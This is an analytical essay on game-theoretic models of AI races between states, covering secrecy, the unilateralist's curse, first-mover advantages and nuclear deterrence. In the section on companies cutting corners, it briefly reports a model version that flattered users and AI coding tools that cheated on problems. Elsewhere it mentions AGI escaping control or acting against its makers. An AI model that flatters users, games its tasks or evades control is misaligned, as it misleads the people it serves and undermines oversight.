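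For a ceiling of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Here, risk rises as teams know more about capabilities. They are safest when they know nothing, although people usually expect openness to calm a race. Openness is not always worse than partial secrecy. With two teams, e = 0.5 and a ceiling of 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public. Extra teams do not always raise the risk either. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win against more competitors.

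Armstrong and colleagues argued that teams might not know their own capability because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. This was more plausible in 2013 than it is now, when developers can test their systems against one another's. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the model, objected that each team in the model sets its safety level once and keeps it to the end. Real teams might become much more careful if they came to believe their work was about to endanger everyone. That would weaken the finding that it is harmful for teams to learn about their own progress, since this is also how they would notice the danger.

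### How decisive the technology is

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Each state's score is its capability minus its safety, and its lead is its score minus its rival's. Its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m is decisiveness, or how reliably the state with the higher score wins. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and over 99% when m is 10.

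More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of openness. States that see each other's capabilities compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety to win if they discover that they are close. When luck plays a large part, cutting safety gains little even in a close race, so the first effect is stronger and openness is safer than secrecy. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness (m) exceeds about 6. Armstrong's result on information is the extreme case in which luck plays no part. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as each state knowing only its own capability.

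In another version of the model, the loser also tests or deploys its technology, so its precautions matter too. Each state's precautions then put it alone at a disadvantage in the race, but both states benefit from them, so each invests less in safety. If the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety and e is 0.8, states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose a safety level 40% lower than they would if only the winner's mattered, unless complete safety was already their best choice.

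The historical cases fit the model loosely. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a close race, and the United States hurried its own programme, failed once in December and reached orbit in January. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons and built six by 1990 without setting off a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Khrushchev boasted about them, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

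The atomic bomb is an example of a change in decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American and British officials believed that money and effort would produce a weapon. The Manhattan Project's costs had reached 0.4% of US national income by 1944, and its leaders went ahead with the first test despite the worry that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which would explain the hurry even if nobody's view of the physics had changed. Most of these cases show states speeding up or slowing down, but the atomic test is the only one in which a state accepted a known risk of catastrophe to move faster.

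In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a fast and open race to AGI would be safer than a slow and murky one. She reasons that states miscalculate because they can't tell what their rivals have or intend, and that a long period of "almost-AGI" prolongs the confusion. This argument supports openness better than it supports speed. Emery-Xu's results suggest that openness helps when rivals turn out to be far apart or when luck matters a lot, but the people most worried about AGI expect a close race for a decisive technology. Kreps also concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive.

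### The unilateralist's curse

So far we have assumed that all states agree on how dangerous the technology is. In practice they will disagree, and the least worried state may decide for everybody. In the two-state game with e = 0.5, caution is worthwhile only for a state that puts the chance of disaster at 25% or more. If the true chance is 30% but one state estimates it at 20%, that state races, and the other's best reply is to race as well.

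Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, showed that an actor may deploy despite the danger even when the actors are not competing. In their model, each of N actors can take a step that affects everyone, and all want only what is best for the group. Each estimates the step's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful and each actor has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

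Suppose that the true value of deployment is −1 and that the errors in actors' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then wrongly judges the value to be positive, and deploys, 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 29% with two actors, 50% with four, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. In one of the paper's imagined cases, twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the air. Nineteen decide against it and the twentieth goes ahead. Under the same assumptions about value and error, if all twenty had acted on the average of their estimates, the chance of a mistake would have been a few in a million. The group errs because its action depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high when there are many estimates, even though nobody in the example is selfish or biased towards action.

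In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin had roughly one or two dozen European rabbits shipped to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Actors who know about the curse can correct for it without talking to one another, by requiring a higher estimate of the benefit before they act. If good and bad opportunities are equally common and vary as widely as the errors, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With the threshold at 1, the chance that one of four actors wrongly takes the harmful step falls from 50% to about 9%, although the group also misses some good opportunities. The actors could instead share their evidence, or defer to a law or institution that decides for the group.

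Rival states would struggle to do any of this, because they hide their evidence, they have their own interests as well as the group's, and no institution has authority over all of them. But the model probably overestimates the danger for the most advanced military technologies. Few states can deploy these at once, and their errors are unlikely to be independent, since their experts read much of the same research. The curse should get worse as a technology gets cheaper and more states (or companies) can deploy it alone.

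The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, by contrast, defends unilateral action. Such action can do good, as the deployment of missile submarines did. Requiring every state's consent to an agreement creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic state can block it, and some good agreements will fail. The model of the curse shows only that too many harmful steps will happen if each actor trusts its own judgement, not whether a particular deployment is harmful.

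### Two RAND models of the race to AGI

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, apply similar reasoning to the United States and China in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of getting AGI first.

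Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected gain by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate, but if c is larger, it is a trust dilemma and both can hold back. For example, if A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, accelerating alone gains 0.3 × 6, or 1.8, so the countries race if c is 1 and could cooperate if c is 3. If x is zero, A − B is e and c is d, the condition for racing reduces to e > 2d, as in the two-state game. The outcome could change if a leader raised B, for example by sharing the technology in return for restraint, or if evidence of danger convinced both governments that c is high.

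Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with AGI failing to arrive in each round with probability p. Until it arrives, both countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress. These returns are C for a country when both hold back and F for one that accelerates alone. If each country chooses one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when C − F is greater than ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c). In the example with a cost of 1, the last bracket is 0.8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, C has to exceed F by only about 0.09. If the chance is 50%, C has to exceed F by 0.8. Cooperation is therefore easiest while AGI seems distant, but governments may not take the danger seriously until it is near.

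Countries can also react to each other from round to round, so each can discourage the other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response. But each would need a way to check what the other is doing, because a country can't punish acceleration it doesn't detect.

Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his basic model, the two countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs each make the competition worse when he adds them. Cooperation can emerge only once he adds existential risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend. The two studies differ on whether repetition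 helps, but in both, a danger shared by the two countries can make restraint worthwhile.

Some of Abraham and colleagues' assumptions make racing a more likely result. In their model, AGI is certain to arrive, exactly one country develops it, and the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They acknowledge that a country might gain more by letting another go first and learning from it, and that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. They also assume that both governments see the same benefits and dangers, which removes the disagreement that causes the unilateralist's curse.

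### Evidence that competitors cut corners

These models all assume that competition makes people less careful. The best evidence comes from AI companies, and Miles Brundage sets it out in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did so. Outside experts typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a new AI model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

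Brundage doubts that companies test faster because they have got better at it. If they had, he argues, then before release they would have fixed more of the faults they knew about or could easily have found. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users found AI coding tools cheating on problems.

He also cites the judgment of RAND researchers that the leading companies were years away from being able to keep out the most capable state hackers, even though the same companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google. So even if a state races to stay ahead, a rival may steal its technology and catch up, then use the technology less carefully.

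The evidence on testing and security is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of competition. A company without rivals might also release faulty products, and good security against a foreign intelligence service is hard to build even without time pressure. The policies are more direct evidence, because they make each company's caution depend on its competitors' caution. The policies resemble the behaviour of players in a trust dilemma, who hold back as long as the others do, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma have no reason to wait.

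Armies may behave differently from companies. Brundage expects armies to delay using AI because their procurement is slow, they are averse to risk and they strongly prefer human control, but he thinks competition will eventually make the disadvantages of delay intolerable. If he is right, a government might give up one precaution after another to keep pace with its rival, without ever deciding to take a reckless gamble.

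### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who favours an American lead, thinks a treaty to prevent the race would be extremely unstable because the reward for breaking out of it would be so great. Hunter Ash, quoted in the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that nuclear deterrence offers no model for restraint. A state can build nuclear weapons and hold them in reserve, but those who fear AGI most think that building it and "firing" it are the same act. A state that held back could not retaliate once a rival's AGI was running. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

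The 50% figure is exactly the threshold in the two-state game when e = 1, so Ash's conclusion follows if losing to a rival is about as bad as the catastrophe. The post, by a philosophy teacher, compares racing with a world in which nobody builds the technology. Racing alone then beats joint restraint only if the expected gain from winning exceeds the expected loss from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is the better choice once the risk exceeds 10%. The harm of losing to a rival does not affect this comparison, because nobody loses under joint restraint. It mattered in the two-state game because even two cautious states were competing to finish first. A treaty would therefore remove the fear of losing only if it stopped the race, rather than just slowing it, and both sides complied. A commenter replied that winning might be at least as good as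 catastrophe is bad, which would raise the threshold to 50% or higher.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating even on the assumptions used to justify it. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If both are true, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. Losing control of the system would also be ruinous, since it could defeat the strongest armies in the world. And the system would make a coup at home far easier. A racing state has to avoid all three dangers to win anything worth having. If each carried a 20% chance of ruin, the state would succeed only about half the time.

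They infer from this that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint looks easy with these numbers, because a state that races alone gives up 8 of the 10 points it could have had. But the numbers are only an illustration, and a government that expected to win safely could choose very different ones.

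Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how a rational state might race. Suppose that Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build, since a 10% chance of ruin is better than a 20% chance. But an agreement that both sides could check might lower its estimate of the chance that China will build. If that estimate fell below 10%, then by the same reasoning Washington would do better to wait, even though the technology would be just as dangerous.

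Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country, and in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on its development and deployment. An essay in Fortune (2026) also compares the contest to a stag hunt, in which part of the prize is avoiding mistakes such as a reckless deployment of AI in a conflict.

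An article in Lawfare argues that the closer the race is, the more sense a truce makes for both sides. Armstrong's model partly supports this, because a close race between known rivals is also the most dangerous, and both would gain most from stopping it. But in a close race the second team could also take the lead with a smaller cut in safety, so the temptation to cheat on a truce is strongest too.

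The case against racing is therefore strong for a government that believes superintelligence would be both decisive and highly dangerous to obtain. It does not show that restraint is safe when the rival cannot be trusted, because in most of these models the best response to a rival that races is to race too. The case is also weaker if the military advantage is only moderate. Katzke and Futerman observe that if AI improved gradually, other states could keep up and no decisive advantage would follow. A rival would then have less reason to attack, and a loss of control would be less likely to be fatal. But a government might still value a temporary lead, and it could deploy first to get one without expecting to dominate anybody.

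## How much the first deployer gains, and for how long

A temporary lead justifies a risk only if the leader can do something useful with it before its rivals catch up. Some states have held leads for years and gained little from them. Many people expect far more from a lead in AI, usually a decisive strategic advantage, which is much harder to get than a head start.

### What a decisive advantage requires

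A decisive strategic advantage has to last indefinitely and hold against all rivals, even if they form a coalition. Its holder must be able to impose demands that a rival would normally fight to resist, such as giving up its weapons or accepting a new government. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which popularised the term, defines it as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. A first-mover advantage lasts only as long as the lead and may amount to no more than winning one battle or extracting one concession.

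A first deployment gives a decisive advantage only if four things are true:

- The technology brings a large jump in ability over what rivals have.
- The state can convert the ability into usable power, which takes weapons in quantity, trained people and a plan.
- Rivals are slow to copy the technology or find a counter to it.
- The state can escape nuclear retaliation, if any rival has nuclear weapons.

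A state that masters a technology first can lose its lead while fielding it. Suppose the leader needs c months to field the technology after mastering it, and its rival masters it L months later and needs r months to field it. The leader then has the technology to itself for L + r − c months, or less if the rival finds a counter sooner. A leader with a six-month head start that needs 18 months to field the technology would do so at the same time as a rival that needs 12, and would never have it to itself.

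If the four conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance of all four would be about 6%. People who expect AI to be decisive deny that the conditions are independent, because an AI capable enough to provide the jump in ability could also design the factories and find the enemy's submarines.

### Chlorine at Ypres

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry roughly 150 tonnes of chlorine over the French lines. Estimates of the dead range from under a thousand to 5,000. Many French and Algerian soldiers fled, leaving a gap of about six kilometres in the front. The Germans advanced a few kilometres and stopped. Their high command had regarded the attack partly as an experiment and had provided few reserves, and the infantry were wary of walking into their own gas. Canadian and other troops closed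 the gap over the next few days.

Germany had accepted the 1899 Hague declaration banning projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gases. German officials argued that a cylinder is not a projectile, and that France had used gas first, by which they meant tear gas. The cylinder argument fits the declaration's wording, but the Hague rules on land warfare also banned poison of any kind, and Germany's defense persuaded few people outside Germany. It also gave Germany's enemies an excuse to use gas themselves.

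Within days of the chlorine attack at Ypres, Allied soldiers were holding wet cloths over their mouths. By early July, about 11 weeks after the attack, British troops in France had chemically treated hoods. Britain used its own chlorine at Loos on 25 September, five months after Ypres. The wind was weak and changeable, and in places the gas drifted back into the British trenches, injuring more than 2,600 soldiers and killing seven. Elsewhere it helped the British take the town of Loos, but the offensive as a whole failed.

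Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army on the Western Front, had warned before the gas attack at Ypres that the Allies would copy the weapon, and that the wind blew towards the German lines far more often than away from them. Germany stayed ahead in chemistry for most of the war. It introduced mustard gas in July 1917, and France did not fire its own until June 1918. Yet gas accounted for only about 1% of the war's military deaths.

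Chlorine gave Germany a real advantage at Ypres, opening a larger gap in the Allied line than artillery usually could. But Germany did not have the reserves in place to exploit the gap, and the Allies could improvise a crude counter almost at once. With those reserves, Germany might have captured Ypres, but that would have been far from winning the war.

### HMS Dreadnought

HMS Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns, while most battleships had four, and was about three knots faster. Britain hurried to build it partly because the US Congress had authorised two similar ships in 1905 and Japan had begun one the same year. British critics complained that the new ship devalued the country's older battleships and so let Germany compete on more equal terms.

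Germany stopped to redesign its own ships and commissioned the first of them, the Nassau, in October 1909. This gave Britain a lead of 34 months over its main rival. But for the first 26 of those months, Britain had only one battleship of the new type in service, which could not defeat a fleet alone. By October 1909 it had four, as well as three battlecruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour.

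Britain's early lead in dreadnoughts won it no political concession. Germany sped up its building programme in 1908, and Britain responded the next year by ordering eight more ships. In August 1914 Britain had 20 dreadnought battleships and Germany had 13. Britain stayed ahead because it had more shipyards and was willing to raise taxes to pay for the ships, advantages it would have had even if another navy had built them first. Building them first mainly spared Britain from catching up, which was worth something because other navies were going to build such ships anyway.

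### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. The bomb enormously increased its military capability, and no rival could retaliate in kind. Among the first deployments of the twentieth century, this one should have been the most likely to give a decisive advantage.

The United States struggled to turn the bomb into usable power. It had about 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Specialists needed days to assemble each one, and few aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to strike 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union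 could therefore, in effect, retaliate without nuclear weapons by invading Western Europe.

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much it mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war in the same week. The bomb was less useful in peacetime bargaining. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, hoped it would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with when the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and refused to give way over Romania and Bulgaria, and the meeting broke up without agreement. That December Byrnes settled for token changes to the Romanian and Bulgarian governments. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to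 Britain as a warning, but the planes lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs.

The monopoly may also have had less visible effects. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied Berlin, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Governments in Western Europe probably found it easier to defy Moscow with American bombs behind them. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that American nuclear weapons made Stalin more careful to avoid war, but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he did not want to look intimidated. Holloway's conclusion is plausible but hard to prove, since nobody knows what Stalin would have done without the bomb's existence.

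The United States also chose not to press its advantage fully. It rejected calls for a preventive war, and in 1946 it offered to put the technology under international control through the Baruch Plan. A more ruthless government might have gained more, but Harmon's findings suggest that it would have faced a long war in Europe first.

American officials overestimated how long the US nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

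| Technology | First deployed or used | Rival's equivalent | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas | Germany, April 1915 | Britain, September 1915 | 5 months |
| Mustard gas | Germany, July 1917 | France, June 1918 | 11 months |
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 months |
| Atomic bomb | United States, August 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 (test) | 4 years |

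The last row understates the American lead in usable nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union needed several more years to build a force that could threaten American cities. The table also leaves out wars against opponents with little industry of their own, where new weapons were most decisive. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 people and lost about 50.

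### The argument that AI would be different

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024, in effect, that a great power facing a rival's superintelligence would be as helpless as the Mahdist army at Omdurman. His own example is the Gulf War of 1991. He puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

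Like Shulman and Armstrong, Aschenbrenner expects the technological gap to come from AI that does research. Millions of automated researchers might make a decade of progress in AI within a year, and then speed up weapons research in the same way. The lead could then grow over time, unlike earlier leads, which shrank.

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks even nuclear forces would be vulnerable. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and better missile defences could stop whatever the other side still launched. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised similar possibilities in 2025, including a breakthrough that would make the oceans transparent and expose submarines. But while Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build superintelligence first, they think an open bid for a strategic monopoly would provoke rivals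 to sabotage it.

If AI made all research ten times faster, a lead of three months would be worth two and a half years of research at the old speed, a little less than Britain's lead with the Dreadnought. A lead of seven months would be worth nearly six years. To open a gap of 20 to 30 years, as in the Gulf War, a state would need research to run 80 to 120 times faster if it had a three-month lead, or about 35 to 50 times faster if it had a seven-month lead. These figures assume that the lead in months stays the same, but it could widen if the leader's AI improved itself faster than the rival's, or close if the rival stole the technology.

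### How far the United States leads China

The American lead is about three months, according to the most recent estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best American models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The American model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared.

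Other estimates are longer. According to the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes a US government test in April 2026 that put that Chinese model about eight months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months until an earlier version of Kimi beat leading American models in some coding tests. The lead may have shrunk this year, but the estimates rely on different tests, so the fall from eight months to three is not an exact trend.

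The lead is also larger in some skills than in others. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated a lag of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was the strongest open-weight model on his measure. Hacking skill matters more to an armed force than a general score does, so the longer estimate may be more relevant here.

All these comparisons cover public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This applies to both Chinese and American companies, so the true lead could be longer or shorter.

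### Turning AGI into power

A state that had built AGI would still have to convert it into power. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and argues that it would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. The AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks cost-effectively compared with the alternatives, which might prove unworkable in some areas.

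Stokes identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance of power:

1. It could raise economic growth and productive capacity.
2. It could give a state more influence over the information that people around the world receive.
3. It could provide new military capabilities.
4. It could escape control, or act against its makers' intentions, on a large scale.
5. It could have political effects further down the line.

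Not all of these would help the state that deployed first. A large-scale loss of control would probably weaken it, and political effects could help or hurt it. If AGI put many people out of work, for example, a government might have to spend much of its new wealth on keeping order at home. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion such effects before they damage social cohesion.

Economic growth is the most dependable of the five, but it is slow. If one country's economy grew by 10% a year while its rival's grew by 3%, it would take more than ten years to double relative to the rival's. At 30% a year, which no large economy has sustained, it would still take three years. A lead of a few months in AI would end long before then, unless the leader stopped its rival from developing the same technology.

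The leader would also have trouble keeping the technology to itself. Stokes advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, and Beijing would probably do the same if the United States did. He adds that AGI may not arrive at a single moment that everyone can observe. A government might then not notice that it was ahead, and miss the chance to use its lead.

### Nuclear retaliation

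James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI is very unlikely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy, 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's. Neither country could safely invade it, because its nuclear weapons could destroy some of their cities. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He sees a conflict between nuclear powers as more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. AGI might greatly increase a state's military strength without making it willing to accept a higher risk of nuclear war.

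A state could escape this situation only by destroying nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, or by being able to intercept nearly all of them. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation beforehand.

Suppose the rival has 300 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one survives. If the attacker raises its chance of destroying each launcher to 99.9%, the chance of a survivor is still 26%. The attacker would also have to know whether 99% or 99.9% was right, and it could not find out without attacking. In practice, failures would often share a cause, such as a faulty sensor. This makes a perfect result somewhat more likely, but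 it also means that a bad result could leave dozens of launchers intact.

Fearon suggests that the rival could make all this harder by using decoys, choosing its moves at random, and keeping its command systems off outside networks. He cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer. A cyberattack on the rival's communications would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government that controls them.

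Missile defence has a different weakness, because nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. A state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory, as traffickers do with drugs, or hide them on the seabed. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. If AI did make the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy forces that hunt them at sea.

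Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reached a similar view in Foreign Affairs in 2025. They considered the use of AI to track launchers and submarines, attack command systems and improve missile defence, and judged that nuclear deterrence would probably survive all three. They also warned, as Fearon does, that states might respond to a threatened deterrent in dangerous ways, such as building more weapons.

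This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner because it holds even if AI is powerful. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, and the coalition had months to assemble its forces without interference. Even if a superintelligence devised a sound plan for disarming Russia or China, a government would have to risk its own cities on something nobody had tried, and Fearon guesses that few leaders would.

Fearon's argument is weaker if the rival has little time to prepare. A new class of missile submarine takes a decade or more to design and build, and he accepts that the speed of countermeasures depends on politics and organisation. A small arsenal is also easier to find than a large one, so if AI improved the search for nuclear weapons within months, a state such as North Korea might not adapt fast enough. Decoys and smuggled bombs take less time to prepare than submarines, however, so the leading state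 would have to act before its rival could use those too.

A more serious objection is that the leader might never give its rival an occasion to retaliate. A threat of nuclear war is credible against an invasion, but much less so against the gradual loss of markets, allies and technological independence. A state that outgrew its rivals for 20 years, and improved its defences a little each year, might eventually be able to dictate terms without ever doing anything that seemed worth a nuclear war. Fearon's auction doesn't rule this out, since the weaker side bids high only when it thinks a vital interest is at stake. But the leader would have to stay ahead for decades, so the objection gives little support to the claim that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

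Fearon thinks that early users of AGI could make smaller gains, such as defeating states without nuclear weapons or taking territory that a nuclear rival does not regard as vital. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. If China were first to use AGI to improve its targeting, it might be able to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Time lags would matter a great deal, because the United States could protect its missiles by hiding and moving them only if it had time.

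Fearon expects AGI to favour defence on land once both sides have it, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross open ground. Hacking might discourage war if both sides were equally good at it, since neither could be sure that its own weapons would work. But a state that could clear every intruder from its own networks and disable its enemy's communications at the same time could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a short time. Fearon does not know whether that is realistic, or whether a state could prepare it without the enemy noticing.

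## Why rivals may attack before the lead is complete

A state that expects to fall behind may attack before its rival deploys, even if neither wants a war. This is puzzling at first, because war destroys things that both sides value. If two governments agree that one of them would win a war 60% of the time, they could split whatever they are disputing 60–40 and avoid that destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. One reason is that each side keeps secrets and has an incentive to exaggerate its strength and its willingness to fight, so each may misjudge what the other will accept. But Fearon showed that war can break out even between governments that know everything about each other, if one of them is growing stronger.

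### The commitment problem

A rising state can offer its rival generous terms today, but it can't bind itself to honour them later. Once it is stronger it will be able to demand more, and no court or world government can hold it to the old terms. The declining state can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

As Fearon explains, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. This can happen without hatred or misunderstanding, and each state may know that the other would rather avoid a war. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise that it would never use its new strength to threaten Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed it.

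The historian A.J.P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, so fear of Russian growth probably didn't cause the war by itself, though it made them more willing to risk one.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. A rising state can compensate its rival for a coming decline by giving it more now. But it can't give more than there is to divide today, and it can't credibly promise to accept less in future than it could get by fighting. War follows when the shift in a single period is larger than the amount the two sides would save by keeping the peace.

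Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A state has to keep paying for the forces that deter its rival, and it may decide that one war would be cheaper than paying for them forever. An arms race with no end in sight makes war more tempting.

### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize, such as influence over a region, that is worth 1 in every period. Each values the next period's prize at 90% of this period's, so the discount factor, δ, is 0.9 and the whole stream of prizes is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10. The declining state would win a war today with probability p = 0.6. Once its rival deploys a new technology, that probability changes to p′. The winner of a war keeps the prize forever, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by c.

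Fighting now is worth p/(1 − δ) − c to the declining state. Waiting is worth at most 1 + δ × max(0, p′/(1 − δ) − c). The 1 is the whole of today's prize, the most the rival could give the declining state. From the next period on, the rival will offer only enough to prevent a war, so the declining state will get what a war would then be worth to it, or nothing if that value is negative.

| | p′ | c | Fighting now | Waiting, at best | Result |
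|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift | 0.10 | 1 | 5 | 1 | War |
| Small shift | 0.55 | 1 | 5 | 5.05 | Peace |
| Large shift, very costly war | 0.10 | 6 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

The war in the top row is wasteful. A permanent 60–40 split would give the declining state 6 and its rival 4. If war also reduces the rival's payoff by 1, fighting gives them only 5 and 3. But after deployment the rival could get 8 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 4, and both states know this in advance.

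When c is 1, the declining state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 54%. The threshold is this high because, under the formula, the rival takes all the gains from peace after it deploys. If the rival kept only what it could get by fighting, the most generous promise Powell considers credible, the threshold would be about 34%. A fall to 10% leads to war in either case.

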